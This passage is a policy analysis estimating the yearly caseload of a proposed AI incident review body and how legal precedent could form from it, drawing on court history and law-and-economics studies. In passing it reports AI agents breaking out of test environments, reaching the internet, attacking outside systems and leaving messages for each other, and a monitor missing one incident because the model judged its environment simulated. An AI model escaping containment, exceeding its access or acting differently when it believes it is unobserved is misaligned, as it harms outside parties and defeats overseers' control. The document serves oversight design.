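The estimates below assume that the review body has jurisdiction over the five leading American developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI), that none of them can withdraw, and that incidents continue at the 2026 rate.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| What developers must report | Incidents that meet SB 53's trigger | Unauthorised access to outside systems, and failures of containment | The same, plus near misses |
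| Evidence used | At most one of the 16 episodes | 13 of the 16 episodes | More than 80 incidents at OpenAI, as California alleges |
| Related episodes | One case for each shared cause | One case for each shared cause | Every incident counted separately |
| Undisclosed incidents | None | As many cases again | None beyond the alleged figure |
| Developers without published figures | No further cases | Covered by the allowance for undisclosed incidents | Four developers with half as many incidents as OpenAI |
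| **Yearly total** | **0 or 1 case** | **12 cases** | **240 reports** |

The middle estimate leaves out the visa applications, the police tip and the government websites. Grouping the remaining 13 episodes gives six cases: one for Irregular's tests, one for the message board and the Hugging Face attack, and four others. Doubling that to account for undisclosed incidents gives 12 cases.

The weakest assumption is the doubling to allow for incidents that aren't public. If every relevant incident were already public, the estimate would be six cases. California alleges that OpenAI had made only 27 of its 80 or more incidents public, which would suggest tripling the count to 18. But companies are probably more likely to disclose their worst incidents, so tripling may be too much. Grouping incidents matters about as much as the doubling, because the middle estimate would be 26 without it.

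The high estimate counts 80 incidents at OpenAI and 40 at each of the other four developers. It assumes that California's allegation is true and that all 80 incidents occurred within one year. The other four developers might have far fewer than 40 each, and if they had none, the total would be 80.

A review body could not fully investigate 240 incidents a year. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's four break-ins runs for an initial eight weeks. If every case took one team eight weeks, 12 cases would occupy two teams for most of a year, and 240 cases would need 37 teams. A body that received near-miss reports would have to screen them and choose a few to investigate, so it might not make many more decisions than in the middle estimate.

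### What would raise or lower the number

More agents would probably mean more incidents. Of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic first reviewed, six (about one in 23,500) ended in a break-in. Ten times as many runs under the same conditions would produce about 60 break-ins. But four of the six runs hit the same company, so the number of cases would grow more slowly than the number of runs. In the Carnegie report, Ziosi et al. expect incidents to become more frequent and more consequential as models improve.

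A wider trigger would immediately raise the number of cases. The federal definition of an SI control incident, for example, would bring in many containment failures. But Hoefer notes that the definition excludes actions directed mainly by an attacker, such as through hidden instructions on a web page. A review body that wanted those cases would need a separate trigger.

Legal protection for prompt reporting would lead companies to report incidents they now keep to themselves, so the number of reports would rise even if the number of incidents did not. The increase would probably be largest for near misses, which outsiders rarely discover.

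Better containment should reduce the number of break-ins. Seven of the 16 episodes would probably not have happened if Irregular's environment had been properly sealed. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automated monitor that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a human.

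But each blocked attempt leaves a record and may count as a near miss, so the same improvement could lower the middle estimate and raise the high one. Monitors can also fail. Anthropic found that one type, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated.

Newer models may also behave better. In Anthropic's simulated replays of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic was cautious about applying these results to the real world. A 30% rate would still produce many cases if developers kept putting models in badly sealed tests.

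The known incidents are concentrated at a few developers, so the caseload could fall by almost half if either OpenAI or Anthropic stopped testing frontier models, merged with a competitor or left the body's jurisdiction. A trigger that required death, injury or a billion dollars of damage would reduce the caseload much more, and the body would then receive most of its cases only after the kind of disaster it was meant to help prevent.

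## How many cases does consistent precedent need?

A review body that decided about a dozen cases a year, the middle estimate for AI incidents, could probably build consistent precedent on its most common questions within five years. Rarer questions would stay unsettled much longer. At four cases a year, most questions would come up once or not at all in five years. These figures come from a simple model with invented inputs, and the histories of real courts complicate them. The European Court of Human Rights set some of its most durable principles when it decided only a handful of cases a year, though applying a principle consistently takes many more cases than announcing it.

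### How a decision becomes a precedent

Suppose a review body rules that a developer should have stopped a test when a monitor reported that an agent had reached the internet. The ruling settles that case, but it becomes a useful precedent only if the question comes up again and the body has published its reasons, so that other developers can see which facts mattered. In the second case, the body can follow the ruling or distinguish it by explaining why different facts justify a different result.

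Keeping the same people from case to case helps keep precedent consistent. Judges of the European Court serve for nine years, and its permanent legal staff track earlier panels' decisions. METR and Redwood, by contrast, assembled a team for a single incident. The companies also need to remain under review, since a rule developed from one company's cases may become much less useful if that company leaves.

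A single ruling usually settles very little. In *Legal Precedent*, Landes and Posner (1976) define the rule that a case creates as the narrowest one that explains the outcome. Developers would learn from later cases with slightly different facts whether the ruling about the internet applies to every agent that gets online or only to agents with hacking tools. Landes and Posner also point out that settlements add little to the law, as do trials over disputed facts alone. Many AI investigations could be similar. If the only question is whether a contractor left its test environment open to the internet, the answer would explain the incident but would not establish how much checking a developer should do.

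Later decisions can also correct the bias of earlier ones. *The Evolution of Common Law* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2007) models appeal judges who have their own policy preferences and can distinguish a precedent, though doing so is a burden to them. Biased judges pull the law away from the most efficient rule, but judges with different views also add distinctions that make the law more precise, and on average the law improves. For example, a strict panel might require developers to stop a test after every containment alarm, and a more lenient panel might later exempt agents that hold no login credentials. Even if the second panel made the exemption only because it favors developers, the rule is better for it, because credentials affect how much damage an agent can do.

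This process needs a series of cases. If the question comes up only once in ten years, the first panel's bias remains law for that whole time. The body could overrule a bad decision, but Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007), in *Overruling and the Instability of Law*, found in a related model that overruling makes the law unstable and that it rarely settles on an efficient rule. A young body should therefore prefer to distinguish its old rulings when it honestly can.

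### How quickly old rulings lose their value

Landes and Posner treat precedent as a stock of capital, like a factory's machines. Courts add to it by deciding cases, and it loses value as conditions change. In simplified form:

stock this year = last year's new decisions + (1 − d) × last year's stock

Here *d* is the share of its value that the stock loses each year. If a body makes *n* decisions a year and *d* stays constant, the stock eventually levels off at *n*/*d*. With a 10% annual loss, twelve decisions a year would build up to the equivalent of 120 fresh decisions. With a one-third annual loss, twelve a year would build up to only 36, and four a year to 12.

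Landes and Posner give the example of a ruling about a collision between horse-drawn wagons, which becomes less useful once people drive cars. To see how fast this happens, they studied 658 decisions by US federal appeals courts in 1974 and 1975. Half of the Supreme Court decisions they cited were less than 9.8 years old, and half of the decisions from other courts were less than 4.3 years old. The decisions from other courts were four years old on average in civil-rights cases and nearly 16 in tort and contract cases. Courts also cite newer decisions on average when they are producing more decisions than they used to, so these ages somewhat overstate how fast a ruling loses its usefulness.

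A later study, *The Citation and Depreciation of US Supreme Court Precedent* (Black and Spriggs, 2013), tracked how often courts cited a case as it aged. Between a case's first and twentieth years, citations fell by about 81% in the Supreme Court and 85% in the appeals courts. A steady decline of that size would be roughly 8% to 10% a year.

AI rulings would probably become outdated faster. A ruling about how to configure one kind of shared software may be worthless once the developer replaces it, perhaps within a year. Broad rulings last longer. Landes and Posner expect a general principle of liability to outlast a decision that railways must post flagmen at certain crossings. A review body with few cases should therefore explain the principle behind a ruling as well as the technical fix, although a principle drawn from one case is easier to get wrong.

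### Why the decided cases are unusual

Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, argued that the lawsuits that reach trial are not a random sample of all disputes. When both sides roughly agree about who would win, they can settle and save the cost of a trial. They go to trial when the plaintiff is a good deal more optimistic than the defendant. In the model, this happens when:

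P₁ − P₂ > (C − S) / J

P₁ and P₂ are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff will win. C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, S is their combined cost of settling, and J is the amount at stake. If J is $10 million and a trial would cost $1 million more than a settlement, the parties would go to trial when the plaintiff's estimate is more than ten percentage points higher than the defendant's.

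Differences that large mostly arise in close cases. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) gives an example in which the two sides' estimates of the facts differ by one standard deviation, a measure of how far people typically misjudge the facts. If the plaintiff thinks the case lies on the legal boundary, the plaintiff puts the chance of winning at 50% and the defendant puts it at 16%. With these stakes, they would go to trial. If the plaintiff instead thinks the case falls two standard deviations short of the boundary, the same disagreement produces estimates of 2.2% and 0.1%, and they would settle.

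Klerman and Lee conclude that nearly all models of litigation and a large body of evidence support the basic claim. Priest and Klein's more famous prediction, that under certain conditions plaintiffs will win about half of trials, has received only modest support.

This selection partly helps precedent, because close cases show where the boundary lies, but it makes decided cases a poor guide to how developers normally behave. A review body with compulsory powers would also have its own sources of bias, such as which incidents developers notice and which orders they contest. A developer expects to face the same body again, so a ruling may matter more to it than to a victim who wants compensation once. The developer could therefore pay generously to avoid a ruling in cases where it fears a bad precedent. The body could limit this by publishing a reasoned finding even when the developer has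 accepted the remedy.

### A simple model

Suppose L cases arrive each year, and each raises one of K recurring questions, at random and with equal probability. Over T years, a question receives on average m = LT/K cases. The chance that it receives none is about e^(−m), and the chance that it receives exactly one is about m × e^(−m). The chance of at least two is therefore:

1 − e^(−m)(1 + m)

Two is the minimum for consistency, since a body cannot follow or distinguish an earlier decision until it has one.

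With 20 questions and a period of five years, four cases a year give m = 1 and a 26% chance that any particular question comes up at least twice. With forty cases a year, m = 10 and the chance is over 99%. These inputs are illustrative, because nobody knows how many recurring questions AI incidents raise, and lawyers could divide the same subject into ten questions or a hundred.

| Cases a year | At least two cases on a question in five years | At least five cases in five years | At least two, if rulings stay useful for only two years | At least two in five years, if each case raises three questions |
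|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | Under 1% | Under 1% | 17% |
| 4 | 26% | Under 1% | 6% | 80% |
| 12 | 80% | 18% | 34% | Over 99% |
| 40 | Over 99% | 97% | 91% | Over 99% |

Obsolescence lowers the figures most in the middle of the table. If technology makes a ruling useless after two years, the figure for a body with twelve cases a year falls from 80% to 34%, while the figure for a body with forty changes little on most questions. If a stable rule takes five decisions rather than two, twelve cases a year are too few for most questions even over five years.

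The last column is more encouraging. An inquiry into the Hugging Face attack could have ruled on when a developer must stop a test, how it must protect its logs, and how soon it must warn a victim. A body that answers three questions in each case gets as much precedent from four cases as it would from twelve that each answered one. But it must investigate all three properly, because a remark on a side issue that nobody argued about carries little weight later.

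Real questions are also unlikely to be equally common. Suppose four of the 20 questions account for 80% of the cases. At four cases a year, each common question then has a 91% chance of coming up at least twice in five years, and each rare one has a 3% chance. At twelve cases a year, the chance is over 99% for each common question and 17% for each rare one. So even a small body could soon have a settled approach to badly sealed test environments but no precedent on the theft of a model's weights, which could do far more harm.

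Counting cases can also understate the value of a good decision. Landes and Posner note that a ruling may be so clear that it prevents later disputes, and so is seldom cited. They think this is rare, but it may be less so in an industry with about half a dozen leading developers. Their lawyers would all read every decision, so one clear ruling could change practice across the industry without a second case.

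### What real courts and boards received

The European Court of Human Rights started more slowly than its judges expected. At their first meeting in 1959, they thought they would sit 20 to 30 times a year, according to the Council of Europe's *First Court session*. The court's *Chronological list of Judgments and published decisions 1959-1998* shows no judgments in 1959 and none from 1963 to 1966. Madsen (2016), in *The Challenging Authority of the European Court of Human Rights*, counts ten judgments in the court's first decade. By the end of 1974 it had delivered fewer than 20.

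Those first ten judgments came from seven disputes, four of which concerned how long a state may hold a suspect before trial. The court decided two of those four on the same day in June 1968 and the other two in November 1969. The pattern was not random, because the European Commission of Human Rights filtered applications at the time and could choose which to send to the court. The court thus built a small body of precedent on one subject with very few cases.

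A few of the court's early decisions also remained influential for decades. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), a case about a schoolbook that British authorities had seized as obscene, the court explained how much latitude it would leave to national authorities. It still uses that approach, known as the margin of appreciation.

Madsen nevertheless argues that until the mid-to-late 1970s the court's judgments had little influence beyond the parties to each case. He attributes this partly to the tiny caseload and partly to the reluctance of France and Britain to accept its jurisdiction. The court responded by reading the Convention cautiously, often in favour of states, to encourage governments to join. Campaigning organisations then found it of little use. A new AI review body could likewise rule cautiously to keep developers participating, and victims could then conclude that it isn't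 worth approaching.

The number of judgments from the European Court of Human Rights grew much later. Its *Overview 1959-2016* gives 837 judgments from 1959 to 1998, then 177 in 1999 alone and 1,625 in 2009. The total had reached about 24,500 by the end of 2021.

The other bodies have very different histories:

| Body | Early years | Later |
|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | Ten judgments in its first decade | Roughly 1,000 judgments a year from 2017 to 2021 |
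| Inter-American Court | Opened in 1979; nine advisory opinions before its first judgment on the merits of a dispute, in 1988 | Roughly two to three dozen judgments a year |
| African Court | Judges took office in 2006; first ruling in 2009, first judgment on the merits in 2013 | A few dozen decisions a year |
| NTSB | Opened in 1967, when the US had several thousand aviation accidents a year | Well over 1,000 aviation investigations a year, but few full reports by the board itself |
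| Cyber Safety Review Board | First report in 2022 | Three reports before its members' dismissal in January 2025 |
| Meta's Oversight Board | First five decisions in January 2021 | Fewer than 250 cases over five years |

The table is only a rough guide, because a judgment about torture and a short report on a light aircraft are not comparable. But it does show that courts with voluntary membership tend to start with very few cases, while the NTSB had a caseload of thousands of accidents from the start because American law required operators to report them.

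Precedent can form quickly when many cases raise the same issue, as happened at the African Court. Many of its cases came from Tanzanian prisoners who had faced serious charges without a free lawyer. In 2015 it ruled in favour of Alex Thomas, who was serving 30 years for armed robbery, and it applied the same principle to other prisoners over the next few years. Tanzania had supplied more of these cases than any other country, but its withdrawal then stopped new ones from there.

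The Cyber Safety Review Board produced three reports, on a flaw in the widely used software Log4j, a loose group of young hackers called Lapsus$, and an intrusion at Microsoft. With so few cases on such different subjects, the board had little opportunity to follow or distinguish its first report in its third.

Nearly 50 cases a year would be plenty in the simple model, but the Oversight Board's influence has been limited because, as Darmon and Reed (2026) point out in *Courts for AI Constitutions*, each ruling applies only to other posts with "identical content with parallel context." The board treats its earlier decisions as precedent, so its rulings can be consistent and still affect hardly any of the posts that Meta moderates. Darmon and Reed also blame part-time members and a structure that divided power between the board, its trustees and its administrators. They are arguing for a rival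 design, a full-time court inside each AI company, so they have some reason to stress the board's failings. Even so, a review body could avoid having its rulings apply so narrowly by stating which other tests and models each one covers.

### Does the European Court follow its own decisions?

A large caseload gives a court the opportunity to be consistent but does not ensure that it will be. *Precedent in International Courts* (Lupu and Voeten, 2012) maps the European Court's citations as a network, in which each judgment links to the earlier ones it cites. The paper finds that the court chose precedents based on the legal issue in the case, not the country involved, and took more care to tie a judgment to its earlier case law when it had the most to gain from persuading national judges. Lupu and Voeten argue that the court cites its own decisions partly to convince those judges that a ruling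 is legitimate.

In *Adjudicating National Contexts*, Esmark, Olsen and colleagues (2021) mapped the court's Chamber judgments (its ordinary seven-judge decisions) from 1998 to 2018 and found that the case law splits to some extent by country. The court sometimes reuses an argument against the same state without applying it as precedent against others.

The two findings are compatible, because a court can choose most of its citations by subject and still develop a separate line of cases about, say, the slowness of Italian courts. The second finding is a warning for an AI review body, because nearly all the known incidents of 2026 happened at OpenAI or Anthropic. The body might develop one set of rules for OpenAI's training runs and another for Anthropic's contractors, and a third developer would not know which applied to it.

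### Making the most of a small caseload

The Inter-American Court used advisory opinions, in which a court answers a legal question without a dispute before it. These opinions can have lasting effects. When the court rejected Peru's withdrawal in 1999, it relied partly on an opinion it had given in 1982. Another opinion, from 1983, arose from a disagreement with Guatemala over the death penalty. Guatemala had not yet accepted the court's jurisdiction over disputes and objected that the request was really a dispute, but the court answered the question anyway.

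An AI developer could similarly ask whether it may give agents internet access during a hacking test if it installs certain controls, and get an advisory opinion before anything went wrong. American federal courts have refused to give such opinions since 1793, but federal agencies do issue them. However, the developer writes the question, and no investigator has tested the facts. If OpenAI had asked in June whether it could run ExploitGym with each agent isolated from the others, it would have believed its description, but the description would have been wrong. An advisory opinion should therefore protect a developer only while the facts match its description.

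Near misses would supply far more real cases. A body with 12 serious incidents a year could add 28 near misses that raised unsettled questions, for a total of 40 decisions. Choosing them for their legal value would partly offset the selection that Priest and Klein describe. Each one would still need a proper investigation, so the cost would more than triple if a near miss took as much work as a serious incident.

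These decisions would need published reasons, which the anonymised totals in the FRONTIER Act would not provide. The US tax authority has long published its private rulings with the names removed, so it is possible to publish detailed reasoning and keep identities confidential, though the law bars other taxpayers from citing those rulings as precedent. Anonymity would be harder to maintain here because there are only a few frontier developers, and a detail such as 1,200 agents running at once would let many readers guess which one was involved.

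The body could also borrow from fields that have faced a similar question. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market and lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails that pointed to the error, but nobody acted on them. The Securities and Exchange Commission concluded that the firm's controls were inadequate, and Knight paid $12 million to settle. The case clearly resembles the ExploitGym alarm of June 27.

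Borrowing precedent has limits, though. Knight had broken a specific rule about controls on market access, and no equivalent rule applies to AI developers. Courts can also borrow carelessly, as the African Court did with the Ivcher judgment in Rwanda's case. The review body should treat a foreign precedent as a reason to be tested against the facts of AI development before adopting it.

General rules could replace much of the case law. A regulation could require every developer to suspend a test after a containment alarm, without waiting for two or five cases to establish the point. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in *Rules versus Standards* (1992) that a detailed rule takes more work to write but saves work each time someone applies it, so it is worth writing for conduct that happens often. His reasoning favours rules here because they would govern testing, which is frequent even though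 serious AI incidents are rare. Anthropic's first search alone covered 141,006 test runs.

It is hard for a regulator to know which rules to write. One drafting rules in early 2026 would probably not have thought of agents that leave each other messages in shared software. Rules also need interpretation, so cases would still have to settle some questions, though fewer than without rules. The regulator could write rules for common problems it already understands and leave the rest to individual decisions.

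Admitting more members does most to build consistent precedent when their cases raise the same questions as existing members' cases. If the number of cases doubles from four to eight a year and the questions stay the same, the chance that a given question comes up at least twice in five years rises from 26% to 59%. But if the new members bring 20 new questions with them, the chance stays at 26%. Admitting more companies that test agents for hacking would therefore help more than admitting makers of self-driving cars.

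Repetitive cases are another problem, as the European Court of Human Rights' expansion shows. Its caseload rose enormously after many eastern European states joined, and Madsen reports about 70,000 pending applications at the end of 2014. Much of the increase came from people bringing the same complaint against the same state. The Court's *Overview 1959-2021* (2022) attributes about 38% of all the Court's judgments to three countries (Turkey, Russia and Italy). After many rulings on the same faulty law, another one helps the applicant but adds almost nothing to precedent.

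### The danger of early doctrine

Some of these remedies would let a review body develop doctrine quickly, which may be a mistake. Seven of the 16 known episodes of 2026 involved the test environment of one contractor, Irregular. If a review body had opened that January, its first rules might have dealt largely with supervising Irregular. It might have treated a misunderstanding about internet access as the main danger and paid too little attention to agents that break out of an environment their developer believed was sealed.

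Early rulings are hard to reverse, even when they turn out to be wrong, because developers spend money to comply with them. A company that has already paid for a costly control has a reason to defend the requirement against cheaper competitors. The body could reduce this risk by deciding its first cases narrowly and letting each ruling lapse after a set period, perhaps three years, unless renewed. But narrow rulings guide fewer people, and frequent expiry would leave a small body with even less precedent.

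There is also a good argument that an investigator does not need precedent. The NTSB does not have to find the same probable cause in two crashes just because the wreckage looks similar, and an investigator who felt bound by an earlier finding might overlook a new fault. An investigator does need a consistent method, so that readers can compare its reports. The Cyber Safety Review Board's report on Microsoft was useful even though the board had almost no earlier decisions to draw on.

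Orders and penalties depend more on consistent precedent than investigations do. If an authority makes OpenAI suspend a training run after an alarm but lets Google continue after a similar one, OpenAI has a fair complaint unless the authority can explain the difference. Under the divided design borrowed from aviation, the investigator could therefore start work with only a few cases a year, while the authority would rely mainly on published rules until it had decided enough cases to refine them.
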